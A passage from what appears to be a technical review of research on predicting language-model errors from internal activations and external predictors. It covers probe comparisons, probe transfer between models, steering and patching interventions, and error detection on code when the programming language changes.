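They emphasise accuracy, which is a poor measure here because, with the question only, the four predictors were 78% to 83% accurate, about the same as always predicting "correct". AUROC is more informative. Subtracting the other model's AUROC from the model's own for each target, then averaging the two differences, cancels out any general advantage of one predictor. With the question only, the average is (0.031 − 0.006)/2, or about 0.01 in favour of self-prediction. Two pairs of smaller models give 0.009 and 0.005. These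 differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't rule out a slight advantage.

When the predictors also see the answer, self-prediction is slightly worse on average, by about 0.02. One likely reason is that a model that has learned a falsehood will tend to make the same mistake when it checks its own answer. Qwen's lead over Llama was larger on Llama's answers (0.087) than on its own (0.054), which fits this explanation.

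Fine-tuning might have obscured a signal that the original models contained, so Xiao and colleagues also used five smaller models as predictors without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 for the other four and 0.79 for itself.

Neither experiment tests a probe on frozen activations. Fine-tuning changes the predictor's computation, so the main result concerns what a whole model can learn to predict about itself, not what its original hidden states contain. Still, each model started fine-tuning with its own knowledge intact, so 10,000 examples should have been enough to find a strong signal about its own errors if one had been easy to access.

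### A predictor trained on eight models' records

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a record of past successes and failures is more useful than access to the model itself. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models of 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared this predictor with eight others, each a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on one model's answers.

On MMLU, the combined predictor beat the separate ones for all eight models. Its average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 80.7% for the separate ones, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on those errors, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.835.

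The combined predictor also worked on models left out of its training. For Phi-3-mini, it scored 0.876, while a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record scored 0.853. For Qwen3-32B, the two scores were 0.877 and 0.876. On TriviaQA, the combined predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were much less accurate until Xiao and colleagues recalibrated them with 5% of the TriviaQA data.

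Some of the gain may come from the amount of data. The combined predictor learned from eight times as many graded answers as each separate one, and eight models' answers to the same question help show which answer is right. In a version that was given the question and only the chosen letter, removing the name of the model that answered lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor seems to work mainly by estimating whether the answer is true, which doesn't require information about any particular model.

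### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue that ordinary test sets can hide private information, meaning information specific to one model. If two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, a probe on the second model's activations can predict the first model's errors by detecting the second model's own. It can then predict those errors as well as a probe on the first model's activations, even if each model has private information.

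Their experiment used frozen activations from three models of similar size: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It worked as follows:

1. Let the target model answer each question, and grade the answer.
2. Give the question to all three models and record the hidden state at its last token, in every fifth layer.
3. Train a logistic regression on the target's hidden states to predict whether the target is right. This is the "self-probe".
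4. Train the same kind of classifier on another model's hidden states, with the same labels. This is the "external probe".
5. Compare the self-probe with the best external probe, first on all test questions and then only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

In step 5, Ashuach and colleagues kept the probes they had trained on all questions. Training only on the disagreements would have let an external probe learn that the target is wrong whenever the other model is right.

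The experiment used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K, which contains school problems). HotpotQA questions usually require two linked facts, and the models had to recall both because the experiment left out the supporting documents.

On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe was slightly better than the external probes on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best external source for predicting the other models' errors. As with Qwen in the fine-tuning experiments, the advantage seems to come from representations that are useful for predicting errors in general, not just the model's own. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

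On the factual disagreements, the self-probes did better for all three models on all three datasets. Ashuach and colleagues put the gap at about 5% of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score. In a later version that added Qwen3-32B as another external source, the AUROC gaps averaged over layers were 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant.

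The published gaps and percentages together determine the AUROCs themselves. For the three original models on factual questions, they are approximately:

| Test questions | Self-probe | Best external probe |
|---|---|---|
| All, average over layers | 0.74–0.80 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Disagreements, average over layers | 0.50–0.57 | 0.48–0.56 |
| Disagreements, best layer | 0.53–0.59 | 0.48–0.55 |

The self-probes therefore perform only slightly better than chance on average. Their mean AUROC across the nine combinations is about 0.54 when averaged over layers and 0.56 at the best layer. In two of the nine combinations, the layer average is so close to 0.5 that the probes do no better than guessing.

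In mathematics, the self-probes had no advantage even on problems where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, the external probes did better by 0.09 to 0.15 at the best layers for the three original models, though each pair of those models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

The factual gap was near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the probed layers, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact it needs, which differs between models. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any model can represent.

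Even the factual signal partly reflects how familiar the subject is, which another model could also judge. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the self-probes kept 54% of their above-chance AUROC on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA.

### How the selection affects the gap

Choosing only disagreements can open a gap without any help from the self-probe. Suppose a target model and a peer answer the same 1,000 questions:

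| | Peer right | Peer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 400 | 100 |
| Target wrong | 100 | 400 |

Suppose also that an external predictor scores each question only by whether the peer is right. On all 1,000 questions, it predicts the target's errors with an AUROC of 0.8. On the 200 disagreements, the peer is right exactly when the target is wrong, so the AUROC falls to 0. A self-probe that produced random numbers would score 0.5 on those questions and appear much better than the external predictor.

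Real external probes learn a weaker version of this rule. During training, they predict better by using the peer's chances of success, because these usually match the target's, but the test includes only the questions where they don't. Some of the gap may therefore come from a misleading signal in the peer's activations instead of a useful one in the target's.

Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation, that the questions on which models disagree are harder and that this somehow favours self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should weaken both kinds of probe similarly, whereas the external probes weakened more. This doesn't answer the objection about selection, because selection would also weaken the external probes more. The depth profile can't rule out selection either. If the deeper layers of every model contain more information about that model's own success, the misleading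 part of the external signal will also grow with depth.

The AUROCs are better evidence. The best external probes scored 0.48 to 0.56 on the disagreements, so they were not strongly reversed. The self-probes' average can be compared with 0.5, the average that a purely shared signal would produce. Suppose two probes measured only the difficulty of the question and both gave each question the same score. On the disagreements, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so if the score had an AUROC of 0.6 for one model, it would have an AUROC of 0.4 for the other, and the two would always average 0.5.

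On MATH disagreements, Gemma's self-probe scored about 0.66 and Llama's about 0.38, which is roughly what a shared signal would give. On factual questions, the average of 0.54 to 0.56 is slightly higher than a shared signal would give, which suggests that the activations contain some information specific to the model. The comparison is only approximate because the published AUROCs come from different pairings of models.

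A more direct test would use conditional probing on all the questions, rather than on questions selected by the outcome, with the peer's activations as the baseline.

For predicting errors in practice, the full test sets matter more, because nobody knows in advance which questions the models will disagree on. On those sets, the external probes did as well as the self-probes. However, self-probes need almost no extra compute, while external probes require running a second model on every question.

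### Reading the answer with another model

An external predictor can also read the target's answer, as in the black-box tests of Liu and colleagues. It can then check the answer against its own knowledge rather than estimate whether the target will succeed.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies this idea to locating the point in a text where a false statement begins. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, processed text generated by Mistral 7B. A detector trained on SmolLM2's hidden states scored 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best detector trained on Mistral's. Neither detector reliably found many of these points, but the smaller model's activations were at least as useful as those of the model that generated the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also detects false statements with linear probes on an observer model's hidden states, but it doesn't include probes on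 the original models, so it can't show how much the swap reduces accuracy.

Users of closed models can see the answers but not the activations, so an external predictor may be the only option. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) built one by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images. The predictor receives the question, the answer, and optionally the names of the benchmark and the model that answered. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers that seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, gave to questions from 20 benchmarks.

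On 1,953 new answers from the training models, Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.863. The models' stated confidence reached 0.610, and combining it with answer length reached 0.649. On 13 models absent from the training data, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.814 and ranged from 0.783 to 0.863. OpenAI released one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, after Hayes and colleagues had trained the predictor, and Pinocchio's AUROC on it was 0.804.

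This comparison doesn't show that an external predictor beats a white-box one, because stated confidence predicts errors less well than a probe does. Orgad and colleagues found this when they asked models whether their answers were true. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) uses results like theirs to argue that a model can contain information about its errors that its self-assessment doesn't use. Hayes and colleagues couldn't fit probes to the closed models, but several of the 13 unseen models are open, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and probes on those would have allowed a direct comparison. They do report an AUROC of 0.878 for a probe, but it was on Pinocchio's own hidden states.

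The choice of benchmarks also makes a high AUROC easier to reach. The models answered 17% of questions correctly on the hardest benchmark and 88% on the easiest. Based on the published accuracies, ranking answers by benchmark alone would give an AUROC of about 0.75, well above that of stated confidence. Removing the names of the benchmark and the model lowered Pinocchio's AUROC to 0.813, but a question's content can also reveal its benchmark.

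Pinocchio does more than recognise hard benchmarks, since its average AUROC within a benchmark was 0.793. On 397 questions that some of the training models got right and others got wrong, its within-question AUROC was 0.726. When Hayes and colleagues swapped the answers but kept the model names the same, the scores still followed whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.705.

The predictor's success on unfamiliar models depended on the variety of models in its training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained it only on the four most capable models, its average AUROC on 11 unseen models was 0.649. Adding three less capable models to the training data raised the average to 0.814. A predictor trained only on strong models' mistakes apparently learned patterns that didn't apply to weaker models.

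### Moving the probe between models

Another experiment keeps each model's own activations and reuses a probe trained on the other model. A standard probe can't transfer between models this way, because the 500th activation in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in another. When Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and activations, the probes did no better than chance.

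In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, they solve this problem by describing each example through its similarity to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors:

1. Choose 300 training examples as anchors and run every model on them.
2. For each example, join the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector g(x).
3. Compute the angle between this vector and the vector for each anchor aᵢ:

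   Rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ).

4. Train a logistic regression on the 300 angles from one model, then apply it unchanged to the angles from another.

For example, if two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the angle between them is 60 degrees, or about 1.05 radians. The 20th number always measures the distance to the 20th anchor, whichever model produced the activations, so the probe's weights keep their meaning. The new model has to process the anchors once, but it needs no labelled examples.

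The test closest to error prediction used correctness probes on the first 128 tokens of solutions to MATH problems. Bakker and Louizos used four models and took each in turn as the new one. The average AUROCs were:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard probe, trained on the same model | 0.779 |
| Anchor probe, trained on the same model | 0.818 |
| Anchor probe from another model, average over sources | 0.752 |
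| Anchor probe from another model, best source chosen in advance | 0.780 |

The last row uses the source model whose probe worked best on the other source models, a choice that required no labels from the new model. This transferred probe did as well as a standard probe trained on the new model. When the problems also changed, from MATH to GSM8K, the transferred probe reached 0.705, compared with 0.630 for a standard probe trained and tested on the same model.

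Successful transfer shows that different models arrange information related to correctness in similar ways. It doesn't show whether that information is private to each model, because the moved probe still reads the new model's own activations. The probe may mostly detect that a problem is hard, which all four models would represent. One could test this by applying the original probe to the original model's activations for the same problem and checking whether its output predicts the new model's errors as well as the moved probe does.

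Probes scored higher on multiple-choice questions, but these results are less relevant because they come from class probes, which predict the correct option. On two-option MMLU questions, the transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.96. The models chose correctly 87% of the time, so a probe could do well by detecting the option the model was about to select. Transfer was weakest for models that often chose wrongly. On TruthfulQA, probes transferred to Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model, performed near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well.

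Transfer also failed on mathematics for one model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The transferred MATH probe had an AUROC of only 0.524, while a probe trained on the model's own labelled solutions reached about 0.785. Its activations therefore contained the information, but the probe trained on other models didn't detect it. GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts, which may be why its activations are arranged differently, but Bakker and Louizos could not separate this from other differences in design and training. Someone reusing a probe on a new model would therefore need at least some labelled answers from that model to check whether the probe still works.

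## Interventions that test whether the model uses its own error signal

A probe can predict a language model's errors from information that has no effect on the model's output. To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers change the model's activations and observe the effect on its output. Attempts to improve a model's reasoning this way have mostly failed, but changing signals of familiarity and confidence strongly affects whether a model answers a question.

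### Steering and patching

A successful correctness probe shows that activations differ between right and wrong outputs, but the later layers may not use that difference to produce the answer. Suppose difficult problems produce a distinctive pattern in the activations, and the later layers use it only to make the writing more formal. A probe could predict errors from the pattern, but removing the pattern would change the style and not the answers.

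Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The vector is often a probe's weights, or the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. A related method removes a direction instead. If h = (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), adding twice the direction gives (5, 4), and removing it gives (0, 4). If the model uses the signal, the change should affect its behaviour more than a random vector of the same length does.

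Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model completes "The capital of France is" in one run and "The capital of Italy is" in another. If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", those activations affect the answer. The result is easiest to interpret when the two runs differ only in the feature under test.

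A probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the direction of a true-or-false probe into simpler features and removed some of them from the activations. Removing features chosen for both their activity and their match to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for features chosen only for their match.

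### Hidden errors in written reasoning

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations with the confidence the models expressed. The models wrote step-by-step solutions (chains of thought, or "traces") to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of each trace, trained on 100 problems and tested on 200 others.

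For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's average stated confidence was 4.87 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. A probe on only the first step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a TF-IDF classifier that read the text of that step.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors but doesn't express them. However, much of the probe's success may come from differences between problems. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems, and 18 of the problems had both correct and wrong traces. On those 18, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for correct ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the reported difference implies that the probe would score a wrong trace higher than a correct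 one only about 65% of the time.

Unfinished solutions could also inflate the AUROC. Yuan and colleagues limited reasoning traces to 512 tokens, and the probe could detect that a trace had stopped before reaching an answer. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 53% for Qwen2.5-3B, yet its probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.98. The token limit would explain both the low accuracy and the high AUROC, though Yuan and colleagues don't report how many traces it cut off. In a separate analysis of 89 cases, the AUROC for complete traces from Qwen2.5-3B was only 0.80.

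### Attempts to correct the errors

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the probe to make the model more accurate. The table gives accuracy without and with each method. For choosing among traces, the baseline is picking one at random.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from errors, best result | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Steering away from errors, strongest setting | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
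| Patching in a correct trace's activations | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Patching in an equal blend of both traces' activations | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
| Choosing among 12 traces with the probe | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Retrying every problem | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |

For steering, they subtracted a multiple of the hidden state's component along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ, with ŵ = w/‖w‖.

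A strength of 1 removes the component, and larger values reverse it. The changes in accuracy were small and could be chance, because with 200 problems the standard error of an accuracy near 55% is about 3.5 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues regard patching as the strongest test. They took hidden states from a correct trace and copied or blended them into a new attempt at the same problem, which often made the output incoherent. Two traces for a problem can differ in wording and length, and a hidden state also contains information about the next word. The incoherence shows that the patch disrupted the whole computation, but it does not rule out that the error signal has an effect.

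Subtracting the error direction, a more selective change, gave a less clear result. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the same problems from 33% to 47%, although Yuan and colleagues describe all four interventions as failures. The published percentages for this model all fit a sample of 15 problems, in which case the gain would be only two more correct answers.

Choosing among traces and retrying problems test whether someone else can use the signal, not whether the model uses it, because neither changes the model's activations. The probe chose less accurately than a majority vote, which was 75% accurate for both models. A perfect choice would have been 88% accurate for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The probe only weakly separates traces for the same problem, which would explain this. Orgad and colleagues had more success choosing answers with probes at the exact answer tokens.

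Retrying helped little, mainly because the models were poor at fixing their mistakes. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to identify the failed problems and retried only those, accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

### What a failed intervention leaves open

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They think the quality of reasoning depends on computation spread across many layers, and that the probe only detects the result.

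Their experiments show only that these changes to the activations did not reliably make the answers correct. Another direction might have worked better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to steer which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B followed. The direction that best separated the two cases had little effect on the choice and produced refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, controlled the choice. The layer and token can also matter. For example, a direction learned at the end of a finished solution may have a different role while the model is still writing.

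Kirin tested seven ways of steering a looped model towards correct answers, including three small trained networks, and none consistently improved success on new questions. One of these networks, trained by reinforcement learning, increased the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These tests were too small to rule out a modest effect. Similarly, *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that Gemma's activations indicated whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, but steering along the corresponding direction didn't reliably change its choices about risk.

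Accuracy may also be the wrong outcome to measure. A model could use an error signal to decide when to hedge or decline to answer, even if the signal contained nothing about the correct answer. In that case, removing the signal would not correct the model's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues did not report whether steering changed the model's stated confidence, which would have been a more direct test.

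### Correct values that the model doesn't output

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of unused information. It calls an error a "procedural hallucination" when the prompt determines the answer but the model gives another one. In one task, the prompt assigned "apple" to the first key and "banana" to the second, with filler text after each, then asked for the first key's value. The filler repeated the competing word 12 times to encourage mistakes.

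With 256 filler tokens in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct word 20% of the time. The researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the correct word from about 50 candidates. When the model chose a wrong candidate, the probe was right 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A probe halfway through the network was right only 8.3% of the time.

This was the most favourable condition. With 512 filler tokens in each gap, the final-layer probe's accuracy on such errors fell to 39.0%. In another task, where the prompt gave the same key three values and asked for the first, the probe's accuracy on these errors was 35.4% with the shorter gaps and 12.4% with the longer ones.

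Karim and colleagues define information as "present but not used" when the hidden state H contains more information about the correct value V than the model's choice Y does. The share that reaches the output is

η = I(V; Y)/I(V; H),

where I is the Shannon information that one quantity contains about the other. A low η means that the model's choice reflects little of what its hidden state contains about the correct value.

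Karim and colleagues' probe predicts the class "apple", so detecting an error requires comparing its prediction with the model's output, as Sun and colleagues did for arithmetic. A model may have an error signal without the correct value, for example when it has no record of a fact but its activations indicate that the subject is unfamiliar. The correct value can also be present without the network detecting that the output conflicts with it.

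The output probabilities might have contained much of the same information, as with Sun and colleagues' probes. Karim and colleagues don't report how often the correct word was the model's second choice, so the advantage over a predictor that uses only the output probabilities is unknown.

They also used patching to find where the model went wrong. Each pair of prompts had the same keys and values, but only one had the competing word in its filler. They copied the output of one component at a time from the run without that word into the run with it. Adding the competing word reduced the margin between the correct word's logit and the competitor's, and they measured the share of this loss that each patch restored. One late attention component, which moves information between tokens, restored 36% in Gemma 2 2B, and one in Qwen2.5-3B Instruct restored 18%. These paired prompts are much more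 alike than two separate attempts at a mathematics problem, so the results are better evidence that particular components affect the answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Interventions have had clearer effects on whether a model answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

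They looked for signals of familiarity with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large collection:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each number aⱼ, called a latent, is zero for most inputs. The researchers compared how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown names. For each kind of name, they chose the latent whose weakest separation between known and unknown names across the four categories was highest.

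They then steered the chat versions of the models by adding a latent's direction to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that follow the question. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" latent in Gemma 2 2B raised refusals to almost 100% in every category. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" latent slightly reduced refusals and, in one example, led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

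They compared these effects with those of ten random latents. They also edited the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The added vectors were about twice as long as the usual hidden state, so adding them might create behaviour that the model doesn't normally show, but the drop in refusals after the weight edit suggests that ordinary refusals depend on the direction too. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had similar but weaker effects.

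The "unknown" latent also reduced how much later parts of the network attended to the name. Some of these parts normally retrieve facts associated with the name, so the latent seems to affect recall as well as refusal.

These latents indicate whether a name is familiar, not whether a particular answer is wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate latent in Gemma 2B that distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, but their main experiments used it only as a classifier. The latents shown to control behaviour are therefore different from the one shown to predict errors.

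### Confidence that affects abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for not answering. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly. Without steering, the model declined 28.2% of questions. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with steering towards high confidence.

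The vector may partly represent the choice to abstain, because Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The vector was also only weakly related to correctness. In a version without the fifth option, the activations before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers accounted for answer probabilities and stated confidence, the remaining correctness signal did not help predict abstention.

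*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) later found the same separation more clearly in Gemma 4 31B's activations, recorded just after the model answered a question. One probe predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as combining stated confidence with answer probabilities. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. Steering along a direction for stated confidence, after removing its overlap with the direction for answer probabilities, still changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

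### Using the signal outside the model

Even if the model doesn't use its own error signal, an outside system can use it to decide when to withhold an answer or send it to a person. The signal only has to predict errors for this to work, so failed steering is no reason to discard a probe. Poor transfer is a stronger reason for caution. When Yuan and colleagues applied probes trained on mathematics to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.55.

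A signal that the model already uses may be less helpful to an outside system. Suppose a model would make 20 errors on 100 questions, and 15 of those errors would be about unfamiliar names. If it declines to answer those 15 questions, only five errors remain, all about names that seem familiar. A familiarity probe can't identify them, even if it would have predicted the original 20 well.

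## Trials on unfamiliar tasks and running systems

Internal signals often lose much of their advantage over output signals when the task changes. In experiments on computer code, probes on hidden states usually predicted errors better than output probabilities did on familiar material, but the gap narrowed or closed on a new programming language. The evidence from robots is mixed. A detector that used a policy's internal embeddings did well on some new tasks, but a later detector did better using only the robot's actions and a description of the task.

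Handing a case to a person is most useful in unfamiliar conditions, where a base model tends to fail more often. Nobody has labelled errors for these conditions yet, so the predictor has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. Some of the earlier experiments included small tests of how well this works, with mixed results. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia questions worked on questions about cities but not on mathematics, and LogitDynamics transferred between image datasets only when its class probes were trained on labels from the new dataset.

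### Code in a new programming language

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared several kinds of signal on two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem, then reread each program and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. Test suites determined which programs worked.

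The two targets in this set-up are whether the program is correct and whether the model's verdict on it is correct. For example, a model that rejects a broken program has given a correct verdict on an incorrect program. The models' balanced accuracy in judging programs was mediocre, at 57% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

The output signal, confidence, was the probability of "Yes" when the target was the program and of the chosen answer when the target was the verdict. It needed no training on errors. The ordinary probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the verdict. LAT, an established method, looked for the main direction in which the hidden states of working and broken programs differed. Counterfactual simulation and the value probe used only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict.

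To test a change of language, Campos and colleagues used the same set of programming problems in Python, C++ and Java. They trained each predictor on one language and tested it on the other two, with no problem in both the training and test sets. The average AUROCs, first in the training language and then in a new one, were:

| Predictor | Verdict, Qwen | Verdict, gpt-oss | Program, Qwen | Program, gpt-oss |
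|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| LAT | not tested | not tested | 0.807 → 0.799 | 0.760 → 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.808 → 0.691 | 0.848 → 0.806 | 0.820 → 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.846 → 0.666 |

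The ordinary probe dropped by 0.09 to 0.17, while confidence dropped by less than 0.01 everywhere. Each language counts equally in both averages, so the drops don't come from testing on a harder language.

For program correctness, the probe's lead over confidence shrank from 0.12 to 0.035 on Qwen, where it was no longer statistically significant, and from 0.16 to almost zero on gpt-oss. LAT and the two verdict-based methods kept a lead of about 0.05 on Qwen, but no trained method significantly beat confidence on gpt-oss.

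The probe kept a larger lead on gpt-oss's verdicts, where confidence was close to chance. This may be partly because Campos and colleagues made gpt-oss, a reasoning model, answer without reasoning. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it reason first raised the AUROC of its "Yes" probability for program correctness from 0.68 to 0.73. That is higher than any trained predictor scored on gpt-oss's programs in a new language, although the samples differ. Reasoning takes much more computation, though, at about 1,100 tokens per program.

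The drop also varied widely between languages. When probes were trained to predict Qwen's verdict, the one trained on C++ had an AUROC of 0.874 on C++ programs, but those trained on Python and Java reached only 0.628 and 0.739 on the same programs. On Python programs, the probe trained on Python scored 0.670, and the probes trained on the other two languages averaged 0.653. C++ programs account for about two-thirds of the total drop, so the C++ probe may have relied on something specific to C++ programs or to how Qwen judges them.

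### The part of the hidden state that controls the verdict

Counterfactual simulation and the value probe rest on the idea that a signal the model uses may be more stable than one that merely correlates with errors. To find such a signal, Campos and colleagues used a form of patching that copies only part of the hidden state from one program's judgement into another's. If h_b is the hidden state for the program being changed and h_s the one for the source program, the new hidden state is

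h′ = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The matrix R picks out six directions in the hidden state. If it picked out only the direction (1, 0), for example, copying from (4, 2) into (1, 5) would give (4, 5), replacing only the first number. Training adjusts R until the model outputs the source program's verdict when run on the other program.

Counterfactual simulation copies a program's six coordinates into 16 other judgements and measures how consistently those judgements change to that program's verdict. The value probe is a logistic regression on the same six coordinates. When the target is the verdict, it is trained to distinguish "Yes" from "No" using only cases that the model judged correctly. Its score, |p(Yes) − ½|, is high when the coordinates clearly indicate either answer, so it measures how firmly the model has reached a verdict.

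On Qwen's verdicts in a new language, the value probe beat the best of the other methods by 0.042, with a 95% margin of 0.021. Counterfactual simulation did equally well on average but required 16 extra passes through the model. The learned set of six directions scored 0.70 to 0.75, while three random sets of six scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the advantage didn't come simply from using fewer numbers.

The advantage didn't extend to program correctness or to gpt-oss. In some of gpt-oss's layers, copying the six coordinates produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but the value probe on those coordinates scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. So activations can control a model's answer without indicating whether the answer is right.

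### Code from a new benchmark

Performance fell more when the benchmark changed than when the language changed. LiveCodeBench contains competition problems, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The next table compares confidence with probes trained on each benchmark, all on the same test set. Campos and colleagues chose the one adjustable setting for confidence on the other benchmark.

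| Target, model and test set | Probe trained on same benchmark | Probe trained on other benchmark | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
| Program, Qwen, BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Program, gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Program, gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| Verdict, Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
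| Verdict, Qwen, BigCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.544 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.507 | 0.478 | 0.598 |

A probe trained on the other benchmark scored below confidence in seven of the eight comparisons and beat it by only 0.006 in the eighth. On verdicts, its score was always close to chance. The value probe helped on Qwen's verdicts when it was trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, where it scored 0.695, but it scored only 0.485 when the benchmarks were swapped.

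Most of the signal that carried over to a new language or benchmark reflected the difficulty of the problem. In a separate comparison on Qwen's programs, a probe applied at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code, reached an AUROC of 0.891 in the training language, compared with 0.886 for a probe applied after the program was finished. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language, so these predictors are poor at choosing among several programs.

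### Questions in another language

*CrossHallu* tested a change of language between English and Arabic, using six models that can answer in both. Two of its three question sets were TruthfulQA and an Arabic translation of it, with 772 questions each. The third, HalluScore, contains Arabic questions on subjects TruthfulQA doesn't cover, such as Arabic culture and religion. GPT-4o graded the answers, and a human annotator agreed with 91% of its grades in a sample of 180.

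The predictor was a small neural network that could use three groups of features:

- **Hidden states:** how much the hidden state changes between layers, measured by its direction and by the spread of its values.
- **Attention:** the same comparisons for the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens.
- **Output probabilities:** summary statistics such as the lowest top-token probability in the answer, and the average change in that probability from one token to the next. *CrossHallu* calls this change a "gradient", but it is unrelated to the gradients of a loss.

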